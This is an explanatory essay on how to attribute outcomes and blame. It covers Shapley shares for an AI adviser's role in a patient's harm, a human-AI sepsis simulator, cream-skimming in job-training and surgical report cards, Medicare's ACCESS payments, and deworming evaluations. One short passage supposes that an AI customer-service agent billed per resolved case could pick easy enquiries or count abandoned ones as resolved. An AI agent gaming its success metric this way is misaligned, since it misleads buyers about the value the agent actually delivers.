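| Wrong AI advice alone | 10 |
| Unchecked order alone | 0 |
| Late test alone | 0 |
| Advice and order | 40 |
| Advice and test | 20 |
| Order and test | 10 |
| All three | 60 |

A failure's but-for effect is how much the risk falls when that failure alone is removed. That is 60 − 10 = 50 points for the advice, 60 − 20 = 40 for the order and 60 − 40 = 20 for the test. These effects add up to 110 points, although the three failures together raised the risk by only 60. The failures make each other worse, so harm that arises only when two of them coincide is counted in the but-for effect of each.

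The Shapley value method adds the failures one at a time, measures how much each contributes when it is added, and averages that contribution over every possible order.

| Sequence | Advice adds | Order adds | Test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, order, test | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Advice, test, order | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Order, advice, test | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Order, test, advice | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Test, advice, order | 20 | 40 | 0 |
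| Test, order, advice | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The shares of 30, 20 and 10 add up to 60, so the advice accounts for half of the added risk. In general, for *n* causes, the share of cause *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other causes, |*S*| is the number of causes in it, and *v*(*S*) is the added risk when only those causes are present. The fraction is the share of sequences in which exactly the causes in *S* come before *i*.

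Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, causes that contribute identically get equal shares, a cause that never changes anything gets zero, and when two effects are added together, each cause's share of the sum equals its shares of the two effects added together. The conditions are attractive, but neither law nor morality requires a court to accept them. The rule also ignores fault, so a company that gave wrong advice after careful testing would get the same 30 points as one that had done no testing.

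The shares depend on how finely one divides the causes. Suppose that a pharmacist and a senior nurse should both have checked the order, and that a check by either would have caught the mistake. Counting their omissions as two causes, rather than as a single unchecked order, raises their combined share from 20 points to about 26.7, or 13.3 each. The share of the AI advice falls from 30 to 25, and that of the late test from 10 to 8.3. A lawyer for the AI company would therefore prefer to count the omissions separately, although the accident is the same.

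A more basic limit is that the Shapley rule can only divide an effect that someone has already estimated. Every number in the first table is a counterfactual. The hospital had all three failures at once, so nobody saw how this patient would have done with, for example, the wrong advice and a prompt test. Someone has to estimate each figure from other patients, and confounding can distort every estimate. If the true figure for advice and order together is 50 instead of 40, the shares become 31.7, 21.7 and 6.7, and the late test's share falls by a third.

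The figures are also risks, while a court deals with an injury that has already happened. If 5% of similar patients would bleed without any of the failures, 65% would bleed with all three. Assuming the failures never prevent a bleed, 1 in 13 of the patients who bleed would have bled anyway. The shares of responsibility would be the same for that patient as for the other 12.

### An AI and a clinician in a simulator

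A simulator can supply the missing counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2025) used one to study treatment for sepsis, the condition that the AI Clinician learned to treat. The simulation includes a few of the patient's vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure. At each step, an AI proposes a treatment, which a simulated clinician can accept or override.

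The method takes one action in a completed episode and estimates how the outcome would have differed if that action had been different. It then divides this total effect into the part that comes through later decisions by the AI and the clinician, who would have responded to the patient's changed condition, and the part that comes through the patient's body.

Suppose a better first treatment would have raised the chance of survival from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20 points. The researchers leave the original first treatment in place but have the AI and the clinician act as they would have after the better one. If survival rises to 55%, then 5 of the 20 points come through later decisions and the other 15 through the treatment's direct effect on the patient's body. A Shapley calculation divides the 5 points by averaging what each party adds when its decisions are changed first and when they are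 changed second. If changing only the AI's later decisions adds 1 point and changing only the clinician's adds 2, the AI's share is the average of 1 and 3, or 2 points, and the clinician's is the average of 2 and 4, or 3 points.

This is more useful than a single percentage for "the AI" because it distinguishes a bad recommendation that harmed the patient directly from one that misled people later. It also shows that none of the effect passes through the decisions of a clinician who always accepts the AI's proposal, whatever the patient's condition. But a court might well consider such passivity a serious fault.

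Outside a simulator, the method needs a model of how patients respond. Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities isn't enough, because the same overall results can fit quite different effects on individuals, as in the example of the two Kenyan shops. Survival rates alone therefore cannot show whether a drug killed a particular patient. Researchers address this by making an assumption about how chance works in the model. They can build that assumption into a simulator, but they would have to defend it for real patients or a teenager's conversations.

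### How people assign blame

Jurors can't simulate how else events might have gone, and they already know the outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. About three quarters of those who judged before the event thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking precautions. This hindsight effect resembles the outcome bias in Baron and Hershey's experiments, but it concerns how likely the harm should have seemed.

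People also struggle to tell which of several decisions to blame. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people who played a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. Players completed six games each and saw their score at the end of each game.

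Neither adviser was reliable, so players did best when they sometimes overrode the advice. The timing of the defence mattered most. Players who launched defenders late and a few at a time tended to score well, while the defence adviser tended to recommend launching several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack mattered much less, yet after a bad game, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack. They were much less likely to do this after a good game (*p* = 0.002). Parakh and Feigh suggest that players blamed their losses on having too little in reserve, and so corrected a decision that had done little harm.

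Players also moved towards more cautious strategies after heavy losses than after big wins (*p* = 0.043), but there was no clear difference between small losses and small wins. A severe result may make people change their behaviour more without helping them understand what to change.

The experiment is weak evidence that delay causes these errors. Every player received the final score late, so there was no comparison group with immediate feedback, and players could see a running score during play. Wins and losses were also not randomly assigned. The difficulty of the games followed a fixed sequence, so a bad game was often a hard one, and players may have been responding to the difficulty.

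The claim that players blamed the wrong decision also depends on knowing which decision was at fault. Parakh and Feigh identified the best strategy from the scores people achieved, but acknowledge that they have no proof it was best. They judged errors partly against a sequence of AI recommendations that many players never saw, because departing from it once changed the rest of the game. They asked players how much they trusted each adviser but did not analyse the answers, so "blame" here is inferred from how people played.

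Even so, the game was far simpler than a lawsuit, since it lasted seven minutes, had two advisers and let people try again. Parakh and Feigh also cite research by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025), in which people tended to credit good outcomes to both humans and AI but blame bad ones on a single party. If jurors do the same, they may look for one party to blame in a case like Raine's, where the law allows several to be held responsible. Parakh and Feigh recommend software that shows users how much each decision contributed to the result. To build it for anything more complicated than a game, designers would first have to estimate what would have happened after every decision the user did not make.

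## Job training and heart surgery: choosing easy cases when outcomes decide pay or rank

Courts examine an outcome after harm occurs. Governments and companies also use outcomes to pay or rank providers, and they announce the rule in advance. A provider can then improve its results by helping people better or by choosing people who need less help.

Suppose a job centre earns $1,000 for every client who finds work, and two people apply for its last place.

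| | Chance of work without help | Chance of work with help | Difference the help makes | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 82% | 2 points | $820 |
| Ben | 20% | 45% | 25 points | $450 |

The centre expects to earn $370 more from Ana, although it would help Ben far more. With 100 clients like Ana, it would report 82 placements, but its help would have produced only 2 of them. With 100 like Ben, it would report 45, and its help would have produced 25.

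Cream-skimming means choosing people who would do well anyway so that measured outcomes look good. It is not always wasteful. If help raised everyone's chances equally, the choice of clients would not affect the number of extra jobs. If people like Ana gained most, choosing them would increase that number. The placement figures cannot show which is true.

### Bonuses for training centres

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) began in 1982 and became the largest federal training programme in the United States. More than 600 local centres offered poor people classroom training, subsidised jobs and help finding work. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) examines how the government scored these centres.

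The main scores were the share of clients in work when they left the programme or 13 weeks later, and the average pay of those who had jobs. The federal government set a target for each score and supplied a statistical model for adjusting it to the local economy and the centre's clients. A centre that met its targets could receive a bonus worth up to 20% to 30% of its regular budget. The centre could not pay this money to staff, but could spend it more freely than its ordinary funds.

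None of these scores involved comparing clients with similar people who had no training. Heckman and colleagues explain that managers need feedback within months, while estimating what training changed usually takes years, costs much more and leads to arguments about method. But early results can also be a poor guide to how the clients themselves will do later. Someone whom training encourages to go back to school will earn less at 13 weeks and perhaps much more later.

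### Comparing the scores with measured effects

A study at 16 of the centres made it possible to check the scores. Researchers randomly chose which accepted applicants could use JTPA services and which were barred from them for 18 months. They surveyed both groups about work and earnings after about 18 months, and a smaller sample after about 30 months.

Heckman and colleagues divided the men and the women into 43 overlapping groups each, by characteristics such as age, education, welfare receipt and training centre. For each group they calculated the average short-term scores and estimated the effect of training on later earnings and employment. If the scores were a good guide, groups with higher scores should have gained more from training. They compared each of four scores with each of four measures of later effects, making 16 comparisons for each sex.

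| | Comparisons | Higher scores went with smaller effects | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Men | 16 | 5 | 0 |

The only significant result was in the wrong direction. Groups of women with higher wages on leaving the programme had gained less in employment over 18 months. This result may be due to chance, since it was one of 32 comparisons.

The data are too imprecise to support Heckman and colleagues' firm conclusion that the scores had "essentially a zero correlation" with long-term effects. Among men, a group with a 10-point higher employment rate at 13 weeks gained an estimated $1,900 more over 30 months, with an interval from slightly below zero to about $3,800. That score could therefore have a useful link to long-term effects. But the government had no good evidence of one when it paid the bonuses, and the results of five earlier studies of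 training programmes ranged from mixed to strongly negative. The most favourable study was of a programme that prepared fairly similar clients for one occupation.

The comparison is also between different kinds of clients, so it tests whether a centre that picks likely high scorers also picks the people who gain most. A centre that taught the same clients better might well have raised both its scores and its effects on them.

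### How much cream-skimming took place

The evidence that centres picked easy clients is mixed. A study of Tennessee in 1987, summarised by Heckman and colleagues, estimated that the placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random. But many eligible people never applied, so centres did not cause the whole difference. Data from four centres are more useful because they follow people through each stage of joining. Among applicants the centres had already accepted, Black people, people without a high-school education, people from poorer families and people without recent work were less likely to enrol, though some may have chosen not to.

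Caseworkers at the job training centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, did the opposite of cream-skimming by favouring applicants with low expected earnings. They apparently wanted to help the neediest, even though this put the centre's bonus at risk. This is one centre of more than 600, but it shows that a financial incentive does not always determine whom staff choose.

Heckman and colleagues also argue that cream-skimming did little to change the programme's total benefit, because no type of client consistently gained much more than others. Over 30 months, women on welfare gained an estimated $3,600, while other women lost about $900. Women on welfare usually had worse job prospects, so avoiding them would have reduced the benefit. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained most over 18 months. Most other differences between types of client were not significant, though Heckman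 and colleagues acknowledge that large differences could have gone undetected. It is therefore safer to conclude that cream-skimming caused no consistent loss than that it caused a small one.

A different calculation suggests that the women with the worst prospects gained least. About a fifth of women earned nothing over 18 months with or without training, and most of the rest gained similar amounts. The calculation assumes that training did not change how the women ranked by earnings. Nobody can check this, for the same reason that nobody could tell which Kenyan shops had gained. If the assumption is right, the women who earned nothing were unlike Ben, and reserving training for them would have sacrificed most of its benefit. The objection to cream-skimming in JTPA would then be that it was unfair to the neediest applicants, not that it wasted money.

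### Report cards for heart surgeons

Rankings can encourage people to choose easy cases even when pay doesn't depend on rank. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. In a survey by Schneider and Epstein a few years later, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards.

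*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with patients in other states from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients had been by their hospital costs in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, these costs fell by 7% for bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but hardly changed elsewhere. Among all heart-attack patients, they rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, so the population had not become healthier. The survey suggests that surgeons were at least partly responsible for the shift to healthier bypass patients, though patients also choose surgeons, as the blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (Healthcare Economist, 2012) points out.

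Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, to find out what happened to the people surgeons avoided. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals can do little to select these patients. The table gives the estimated effects of the report cards within a year of admission. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's report cards began to have an effect.

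| | Not in hospital during the previous year | In hospital during the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | Up 0.8 to 1.4 points | No clear change |
| Had angioplasty (widening an artery with a balloon) | Down 1.0 to 1.7 points, not significant | Down 1.5 to 1.7 points |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 points | Up 2.1 points |
| Returned with another heart attack | Down 0.1 points, not significant | Up 0.4 points |
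| Died | No clear change | Up 0.4 to 0.8 points, significant only at the top of the range |

The extra operations went to healthier patients, who benefited slightly. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties and more complications. Yet among bypass patients, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Dranove and colleagues attribute this fall to the healthier mix of patients, though earlier researchers had taken similar falls in New York as evidence of better surgery.

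The rise in heart failure seems too large for the missing procedures alone to explain, because each angioplasty withheld would have had to cause more than one extra readmission. Dranove and colleagues suggest that longer delays and a general caution about invasive treatment also contributed. Something else in the two states could also have played a part, though the estimate stayed around 1.5 points when they compared the two states only with their neighbours or allowed for earlier trends.

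Report cards had a benefit too. The sickest heart-attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. The study covers at most the first four years of report cards. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might stop operating and others might improve.

### How risk adjustment works, and what it misses

Both states adjusted their death rates for how ill each surgeon's patients had been. Analysts usually do this by fitting a model to past operations:

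log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is a patient's risk of death, the *x*'s are recorded facts such as age or diabetes, and the *b*'s are weights that the analysts estimate from the data. Adding up the predicted risks of a surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. Then

risk-adjusted death rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × average death rate

Suppose the model predicts a 1% risk of death for patients without diabetes and 5% for patients with it. The average death rate is 3%. The record does not distinguish mild diabetes, with a true risk of 3%, from severe diabetes, with a true risk of 7%. Three equally skilled surgeons each operate on 100 patients without diabetes and 100 with it.

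| Patients with diabetes | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Risk-adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half mild, half severe | 6 | 6 | 3% |
| All mild | 6 | 4 | 2% |
| All severe | 6 | 8 | 4% |

The surgeon who refuses severe cases appears twice as good as the one who accepts them. Severity is a hidden confounder, and surgeons can select patients by it because they examine the patient, while the analyst sees only the record. The JTPA targets had the same weakness. A model could lower the target for clients without a diploma, but a caseworker could still interview those clients and pick the most promising.

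Surgeons would still have some reasons to refuse sick patients even if severity were recorded. Dranove and colleagues point out that weak surgeons may do almost as well as good ones on healthy patients, so a weak surgeon can hide their lack of skill by avoiding the sick. Scores also depend on chance. A surgeon of average skill with 6 expected deaths could easily have anywhere from 2 to 10, which gives an adjusted death rate between 1% and 5%. Sick patients add most of this uncertainty, so a surgeon who fears a very bad score more than they value a very good one has a reason to avoid them.

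### The case for outcome pay, and some repairs

Paying for activity also has faults. A training centre that earns a fee per lesson has a reason to give more lessons, whether or not they lead to work. Paying for outcomes lets staff choose their methods and can redirect an organisation that has become idle or pursues other aims. But it is hard to pay only for the difference the help makes, and not for jobs people would have found anyway.

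A payer could start by paying more for hard cases, as some states did when they added JTPA rewards for serving particular groups. In the invented example, the centre would have to receive about $1,820 for placing Ben to gain as much from taking him as from taking Ana. This helps only if the payer can identify people like Ben, and a centre may still choose the easiest clients among them.

A comparison group would let the payer reward only placements above the number expected without help. The centre would then be paid for 2 placements per 100 clients like Ana and 25 per 100 clients like Ben. But by the formula used for the Nairobi trial, detecting the 2-point gain for clients like Ana would take about 6,000 people in each group, while detecting the 25-point gain for clients like Ben would take about 50. Few centres serve enough people in a year to measure small gains. Without random assignment,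 the payer must also trust a statistical comparison, which it can check only where a trial exists.

The payer could also assign clients to providers at random and forbid refusals. Differences in the providers' results would then be fair evidence of which provider works better. To learn whether any provider does better than no help, the payer would have to leave some people without one, at least for a time. Forbidding refusals also wouldn't stop a provider from spending very little on Ben.

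Dranove and colleagues suggest studying whether surgical report cards would work better if they covered everyone with an illness instead of everyone who has an operation. A hospital could not then improve its score simply by refusing to operate. Heckman and colleagues want long-term studies of job training to identify which early measures predict lasting gains before anyone bases payments on them.

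### Medicare's ACCESS payments

In July 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, began a voluntary ten-year test of paying for outcomes in technology-supported care, including care that uses AI. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the rules in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. Providers manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, using tools such as AI-guided exercise therapy supervised by a physical therapist. CMS argues that paying for each activity is a poor fit for such care because software can multiply billable activities at little cost.

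CMS pays providers according to how much patients improve from their own starting points. For high blood pressure, for example, the upper reading must fall by 10 mmHg or end below 130. According to Jones Day's *ACCESS Granted* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers earn $90 to $420 per patient a year. CMS withholds half until the year ends, and providers can recover all of it if at least half of their patients meet their targets. TechTarget's *Will ACCESS move the needle on tech-enabled chronic care?* gives a lower top rate of $360 and specifies that patients must complete 12 months and meet every required target.

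Measuring from a patient's starting point removes some of the advantage of choosing healthy people, but not all of it. A patient whose blood pressure starts at 132 mmHg can pass with a fall of 3, which ordinary variation between readings could produce, while one who starts at 170 needs a fall of 10. The payment is also the same no matter how many of a track's conditions a patient has. If a patient has an 80% chance of meeting each target independently, the chance of meeting all three is 51%.

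The 50% threshold can also reward the wrong provider. A provider whose patients were all like Ana would pass without doing anything, since 80% would succeed unaided. If they were all like Ben, 45% would succeed and the provider would lose part of its payment, even though it had more than doubled their success rate. But a provider needs only 14 patients like Ana in every 100 to reach the threshold, and after that it has no financial reason to prefer them.

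CMS has included safeguards against choosing easy cases. Providers may propose extra medical exclusions, but CMS must approve them, and no exclusion can cover a whole condition. Providers must treat all of a patient's qualifying conditions within a track. They may remove patients only in limited circumstances, such as when a patient moves out of the area or there is a documented loss of contact. If later readings show that a patient never had high blood pressure, that patient leaves the programme, and CMS may audit providers with many such cases.

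CMS also randomly assigns some people to a control group, which should help it judge whether the programme works on average. But for payment, it compares patients with their own starting points rather than with the control group, so a provider can earn money for improvements that would have happened anyway. CMS will publish risk-adjusted results for each provider. Mondaq's *Application Window Opens Soon For CMS ACCESS Model* noted before applications opened that CMS had not explained how it would calculate these results or whether they would affect payment.

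Critics have focused on other problems. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk to its payment models, including ACCESS, faster than many providers can build the data systems they need. TechTarget reports that gaps in ACCESS could slow its adoption or make it unsustainable.

Nobody has yet measured selection in ACCESS, and the concern about it rests on incentives and earlier programmes. The first patients joined in July 2026, so none can have completed the 12 months that decide payment. CMS already plans to add conditions such as chronic lung disease and substance use disorder in 2027 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). CMS could look for selection well before the first payments are final by comparing how ill enrolled patients were at the start with how ill other eligible people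 in the same area were.

### AI agents billed per resolved case

Some companies that sell AI customer-service agents charge for each case the agent resolves. CMS describes ACCESS as part of this broader shift in the pricing of AI services. An extra case costs a software company little, so the company can better afford to go unpaid for cases that fail.

Suppose a company pays $1 for each enquiry an AI agent resolves, and the agent resolves 600 of 1,000 and passes the rest to human staff. If 450 of those 600 customers would have found the answer on the company's help pages, the company has paid $600 for 150 additional resolutions, or $4 each. The agent may have had good reasons for passing difficult cases to staff, but the bill would be the same if the seller had designed it to pick easy ones. A seller that counts an enquiry as resolved when the customer stops replying would also earn a fee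 when a customer gives up.

Here too, the concern comes from the incentive, not from data showing that easy cases are being chosen. A buyer could measure what it is paying for by sending a random share of enquiries to the help pages first, then counting how many customers in each group still have the same problem a week later.

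## Deworming in Kenyan schools: what aid evaluation learned about slow outcomes

Payment schemes need results within months, but some benefits take decades to appear. In 1998 a charity began treating schoolchildren for intestinal worms in Busia, a farming district in western Kenya. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory et al., 2021) estimates that 15 to 20 years later, pupils whose schools started treatment earlier lived in households that spent 14% more per person. The drugs cost less than a dollar per child per year, so even a much smaller gain would make them an excellent investment, but sceptics doubt that the drugs caused the gain.

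### Starting in some schools before others

The charity could not afford to treat all 75 schools at once, so it divided them into three groups of 25 and started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) used this phased start as an experiment, with the third group as the control. On average, pupils in the first two groups were due to get 2.4 more years of treatment than pupils in the third. About 75% of pupils in the treatment schools took the drugs, compared with under 5% in the control schools.

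Staff listed the schools by area and number of pupils, then put every third school in the same group. The three groups looked alike at the start, but this method was not quite random, and a lottery would have protected better against hidden differences.

Assigning whole schools mattered because treating one child reduces the spread of worms to others. Suppose half the pupils in a school take the drugs, and infection falls from 60% to 10% among them and from 60% to 40% among their classmates. Comparing the two groups shows a benefit of 30 percentage points, but infection fell by 50 points among the treated pupils, and the comparison misses the 20-point fall among their classmates. These spillovers make a treatment look worse than it is, whereas in the invented town of job seekers they made advice look better.

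Over the first two years, absence fell by a quarter in the treatment schools. Untreated pupils there and in neighbouring schools also had fewer infections and better attendance, but test scores did not improve.

In 2015, researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published two reanalyses. Aiken and colleagues repeated the original calculations and found errors, including one in the code that counted nearby schools. The corrected results still showed higher attendance at treated schools, but most of the evidence for gains at other schools up to 6 km away disappeared. Davey and colleagues used different statistical methods and found strong evidence of better attendance with the two years combined, but weaker evidence with each year analysed separately. They judged the risk of bias to be high. Miguel and Kremer, with Joan Hamory Hicks, replied that spillovers were still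 clear over shorter distances and that splitting the data by year made a real effect harder to detect. The gain in attendance at treated schools therefore has better support than the wider spillovers.

### Finding people after twenty years

The researchers chose about 7,500 of the pupils at random and followed them into adulthood, sending interviewers across Kenya and abroad. In the latest round, from 2017 to 2019, their "effective" survey rate was 84% among people still alive. This rate adjusts for a second, more intensive search for a random sample of the people missed at first. For example, if a team easily finds 70% of people, searches hard for a random quarter of the rest and finds half of those, its effective rate is 85%. Each person found in the second search counts as four, to represent the people left out of that search.

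Similar shares of the treatment and control groups were missing, about 16% of each. The missing people could still bias the result, but they would have to be very unusual to explain all of it. The 14% gain in consumption would disappear only if the people missing from treatment schools consumed about $1,600 less a year than those missing from control schools. Average consumption in the control group was about $2,150.

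The table shows the main estimates in 2017 dollars, adjusted for Kenyan prices. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Estimated effect per year | As a share of the control average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption per person | $305 | 14% | −0.3% to 29% |
| The person's own earnings | $80 | 7% | −6% to 19% |
| Consumption, pupils over 12 in 1998 | $886 | 46% | 24% to 69% |
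| Consumption, pupils aged 12 or under | −$179 | −8% | −23% to 8% |

Hamory and colleagues registered consumption and earnings in advance as their two main outcomes, and they acknowledge that neither effect is significant at the usual level for the whole sample. Their abstract gives the 14% gain in consumption but leaves out the 7% gain in total earnings. It also reports a 13% rise in hourly earnings, which they could calculate only for people who had worked at least 10 hours in the past week. If deworming influenced who worked that much, the hourly comparison is no longer between randomly assigned groups.

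The split by age is puzzling. A 46% gain for older pupils from two or three extra years of cheap pills is hard to believe, and younger pupils seem to have gained nothing. In their registered plan, the researchers predicted minimal age differences by the 20-year survey because almost everyone would have left school by then. They now suggest that many older control pupils left school before their treatment began, so the comparison for older pupils was closer to one between treatment and no treatment. They also found that deworming added almost half a year of schooling for older pupils and hardly any for younger ones. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

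### Why sceptics and defenders still disagree

Sceptics ask how a treatment with little visible effect on children's bodies could make them much richer as adults. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has repeatedly found no clear average benefit from treating whole populations. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares Cochrane's 2019 estimate of weight gain, 0.11 kg (−0.01 to 0.24), with a rival estimate of 0.13 kg (0.03 to 0.24). The two estimates are nearly the same, although only the rival's interval excludes zero. The two sides now disagree mostly about what such a small average means.

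Defenders answer that mass treatment includes many children with no worms, who cannot gain from it. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?* divides each trial's average effect by the share of children infected and finds a weight gain of about 0.3 kg per infected child. The gain may be larger for children with serious infections, who made up only 2% to 16% of the population in the trials that reported their share.

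That argument makes the Kenyan result more believable but less useful elsewhere. In Busia, over 90% of pupils had worms and more than a third had moderate or heavy infections, probably in part because of floods in 1997 and 1998. The benefit should be much smaller in a district where 5% of children have moderate or heavy infections.

*The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* argues that the case for mass deworming rests on more than one study. Children in the treated Kenyan communities who were too young for the school programme had better cognitive test scores ten years later, and a separate randomised programme in Uganda also seems to have raised later test scores. The Ugandan evidence is more independent, because if the Kenyan treatment areas happened to have better prospects from the start, their younger children would have benefited from that too.

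Deworming costs so little that a funder can justify it on weaker evidence. Hamory and colleagues calculate that a gain of only $8 a year, from 10 to 25 years after treatment, would give a return of 10% a year. The estimated gain in earnings is $80 a year, so a funder who thinks that estimate has a one-in-ten chance of being right, and otherwise expects no gain, would still expect about the same return.

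However, no realistic trial could confirm a gain of $8. The standard error for earnings is $76, and a trial would need to reduce it to about $3 to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. That would take roughly 700 times as much data, or more than 50,000 schools. A funder can reasonably pay for deworming without knowing whether it raises incomes, but should not describe the 14% as established.

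### Checking a weaker method against an experiment

Many programmes have no control group, so researchers compare participants with similar people elsewhere. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested how well this works, using a 1970s experiment that had randomly assigned disadvantaged Americans to a job-training programme. He replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and checked whether standard statistical methods could recover the experimental result. *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (2018) notes that very few of his estimates came close.

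Later researchers mostly use a subset of the men in his data. The 185 trainees earned about $6,350 in 1978, compared with $4,550 in the randomly assigned control group, so training raised earnings by about $1,800. *Optimal transport weights for causal inference* (2021) gives an interval of $551 to $3,038 for this estimate. In a national survey, 15,992 men earned about $14,850 on average. Comparing the trainees with them would suggest that training lowered earnings by $8,500, because most of the survey men had never faced job prospects as poor as the trainees'.

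In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba got close to the experimental result by comparing trainees with men from surveys who had a similar estimated chance of joining the programme. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied in 2005 that this success depended heavily on which trainees and background facts the analysis included. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that nonexperimental methods can sometimes match an experiment, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when a match is likely.

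The test is less decisive than its fame suggests. *A joint test of unconfoundedness and common trends* (2024) uses another survey for comparison and gets estimates from about $1,500 to $3,000. All of them fall within the experiment's interval, so the experiment cannot show which is best. Analysts also now know that the answer to aim for is about $1,800, so someone who tries ten methods on these data can pick the one that comes closest. They could not do this when evaluating a new programme, because they would not know the answer in advance.

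### Difference-in-differences in the Millennium Villages

The Millennium Villages Project began in 2005 and spent heavily on farming, health, schools and roads in selected African villages. In 2010 it reported large improvements after three years and attributed them to the project. One of the "biggest impacts" in Sauri, its Kenyan site, was a fourfold rise in the share of households with a mobile phone. But *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2010) pointed out that phone ownership was rising about as much in the surrounding region.

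They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison area from the change in the project area:

effect = (after − before, in the project area) − (after − before, in the comparison area)

For example, Clemens and Demombynes cite maize yields for Sauri and the nearby Western Lowlands, though the figures come from different surveys and slightly different years.

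| Tons of maize per hectare | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauri (2005 to 2008) | 1.9 | 5.0 | +3.1 |
| Western Lowlands (2004 to 2007) | 0.57 | 1.25 | +0.68 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +2.4 |

By this calculation, the project accounts for 2.4 of the 3.1 tons. The method allows the two areas to start at different levels, but it assumes that yields in both would have risen by the same amount without the project. Sauri's yields started more than three times as high as those in the Western Lowlands, so it might be more natural to assume the same percentage growth. Yields in the Western Lowlands multiplied by about 2.2, and the same growth would have taken Sauri from 1.9 to about 4.2 tons without the project. The project then accounts for only about 0.8 tons. We can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

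When Clemens and Demombynes accounted for outside trends, the gains in Kenya and Ghana were often only about half as large as the before-and-after gains. The apparent gain shrank substantially for 6 of 7 indicators in Kenya, 8 of 9 in Ghana and 4 of 9 in Nigeria. They did not claim to have measured the true effects. The project had chosen villages with local political support, and Sauri had worked with aid groups for 15 years, so it might have developed differently from its neighbours even without the project.

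A study of a campaign against hookworm in the American South in the 1910s depends on the same assumption. It compared changes in heavily infected areas with changes in lightly infected ones. *Deworming and Development* reports the study's conclusion that persistent childhood infection lowered adult income by 40%. David Roodman reanalyzed the study and questioned whether the campaign caused the gains, because the heavily infected areas had already been catching up.

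A later evaluation compared ten Millennium Village sites with villages that researchers selected afterwards, and found favourable effects on 30 of 40 outcomes. Another team collected data from the start at a newer site in northern Ghana and reported mostly null results. In *Reconciling Evaluations of the Millennium Villages Project*, Gelman, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) argue that the Ghanaian site ran for less than five years instead of ten, and that one site is too few to reveal a variable effect. They are right that a non-significant result does not prove there was no effect. But all four worked on the favourable evaluation, and one had led the project. They also accept that hidden differences between villages may explain part of the disagreement.

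### Text messages and monsoon forecasts

Aid organisations also give advice, and they can test it in the same way. Fabregas, Kremer, On and others combined six randomised trials of farming advice sent by text message in Kenya and Rwanda, and found that the messages raised the odds of following the recommendations by 22% (16% to 29%). The trials mostly measured this by purchases of products such as lime, which makes soil less acidic. If 10% of farmers would buy lime without the messages, about 12% would buy it with them. Such a small change can be worthwhile because texts cost almost nothing, but buying lime does not guarantee a better harvest.

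A forecast is harder to evaluate because it should lead different people to do different things. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 250 villages in southern India to receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive, an offer of insurance, or neither. Farmers who received a worse forecast than they had expected planted less land, and those who received a better one spent more on inputs such as seed and fertiliser. An average over all farmers could therefore show almost no change in planting even if everyone used the forecast. The researchers avoided this problem by asking farmers what they expected before giving them the forecast.

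Weather also limits what researchers can learn from one season. If a forecast is right in seven years out of ten, a one-year trial has a 30% chance of testing it in a year when it is wrong. Adding villages in the same region hardly reduces that risk, because they share a monsoon. Researchers need results from several years, or from regions with different weather.

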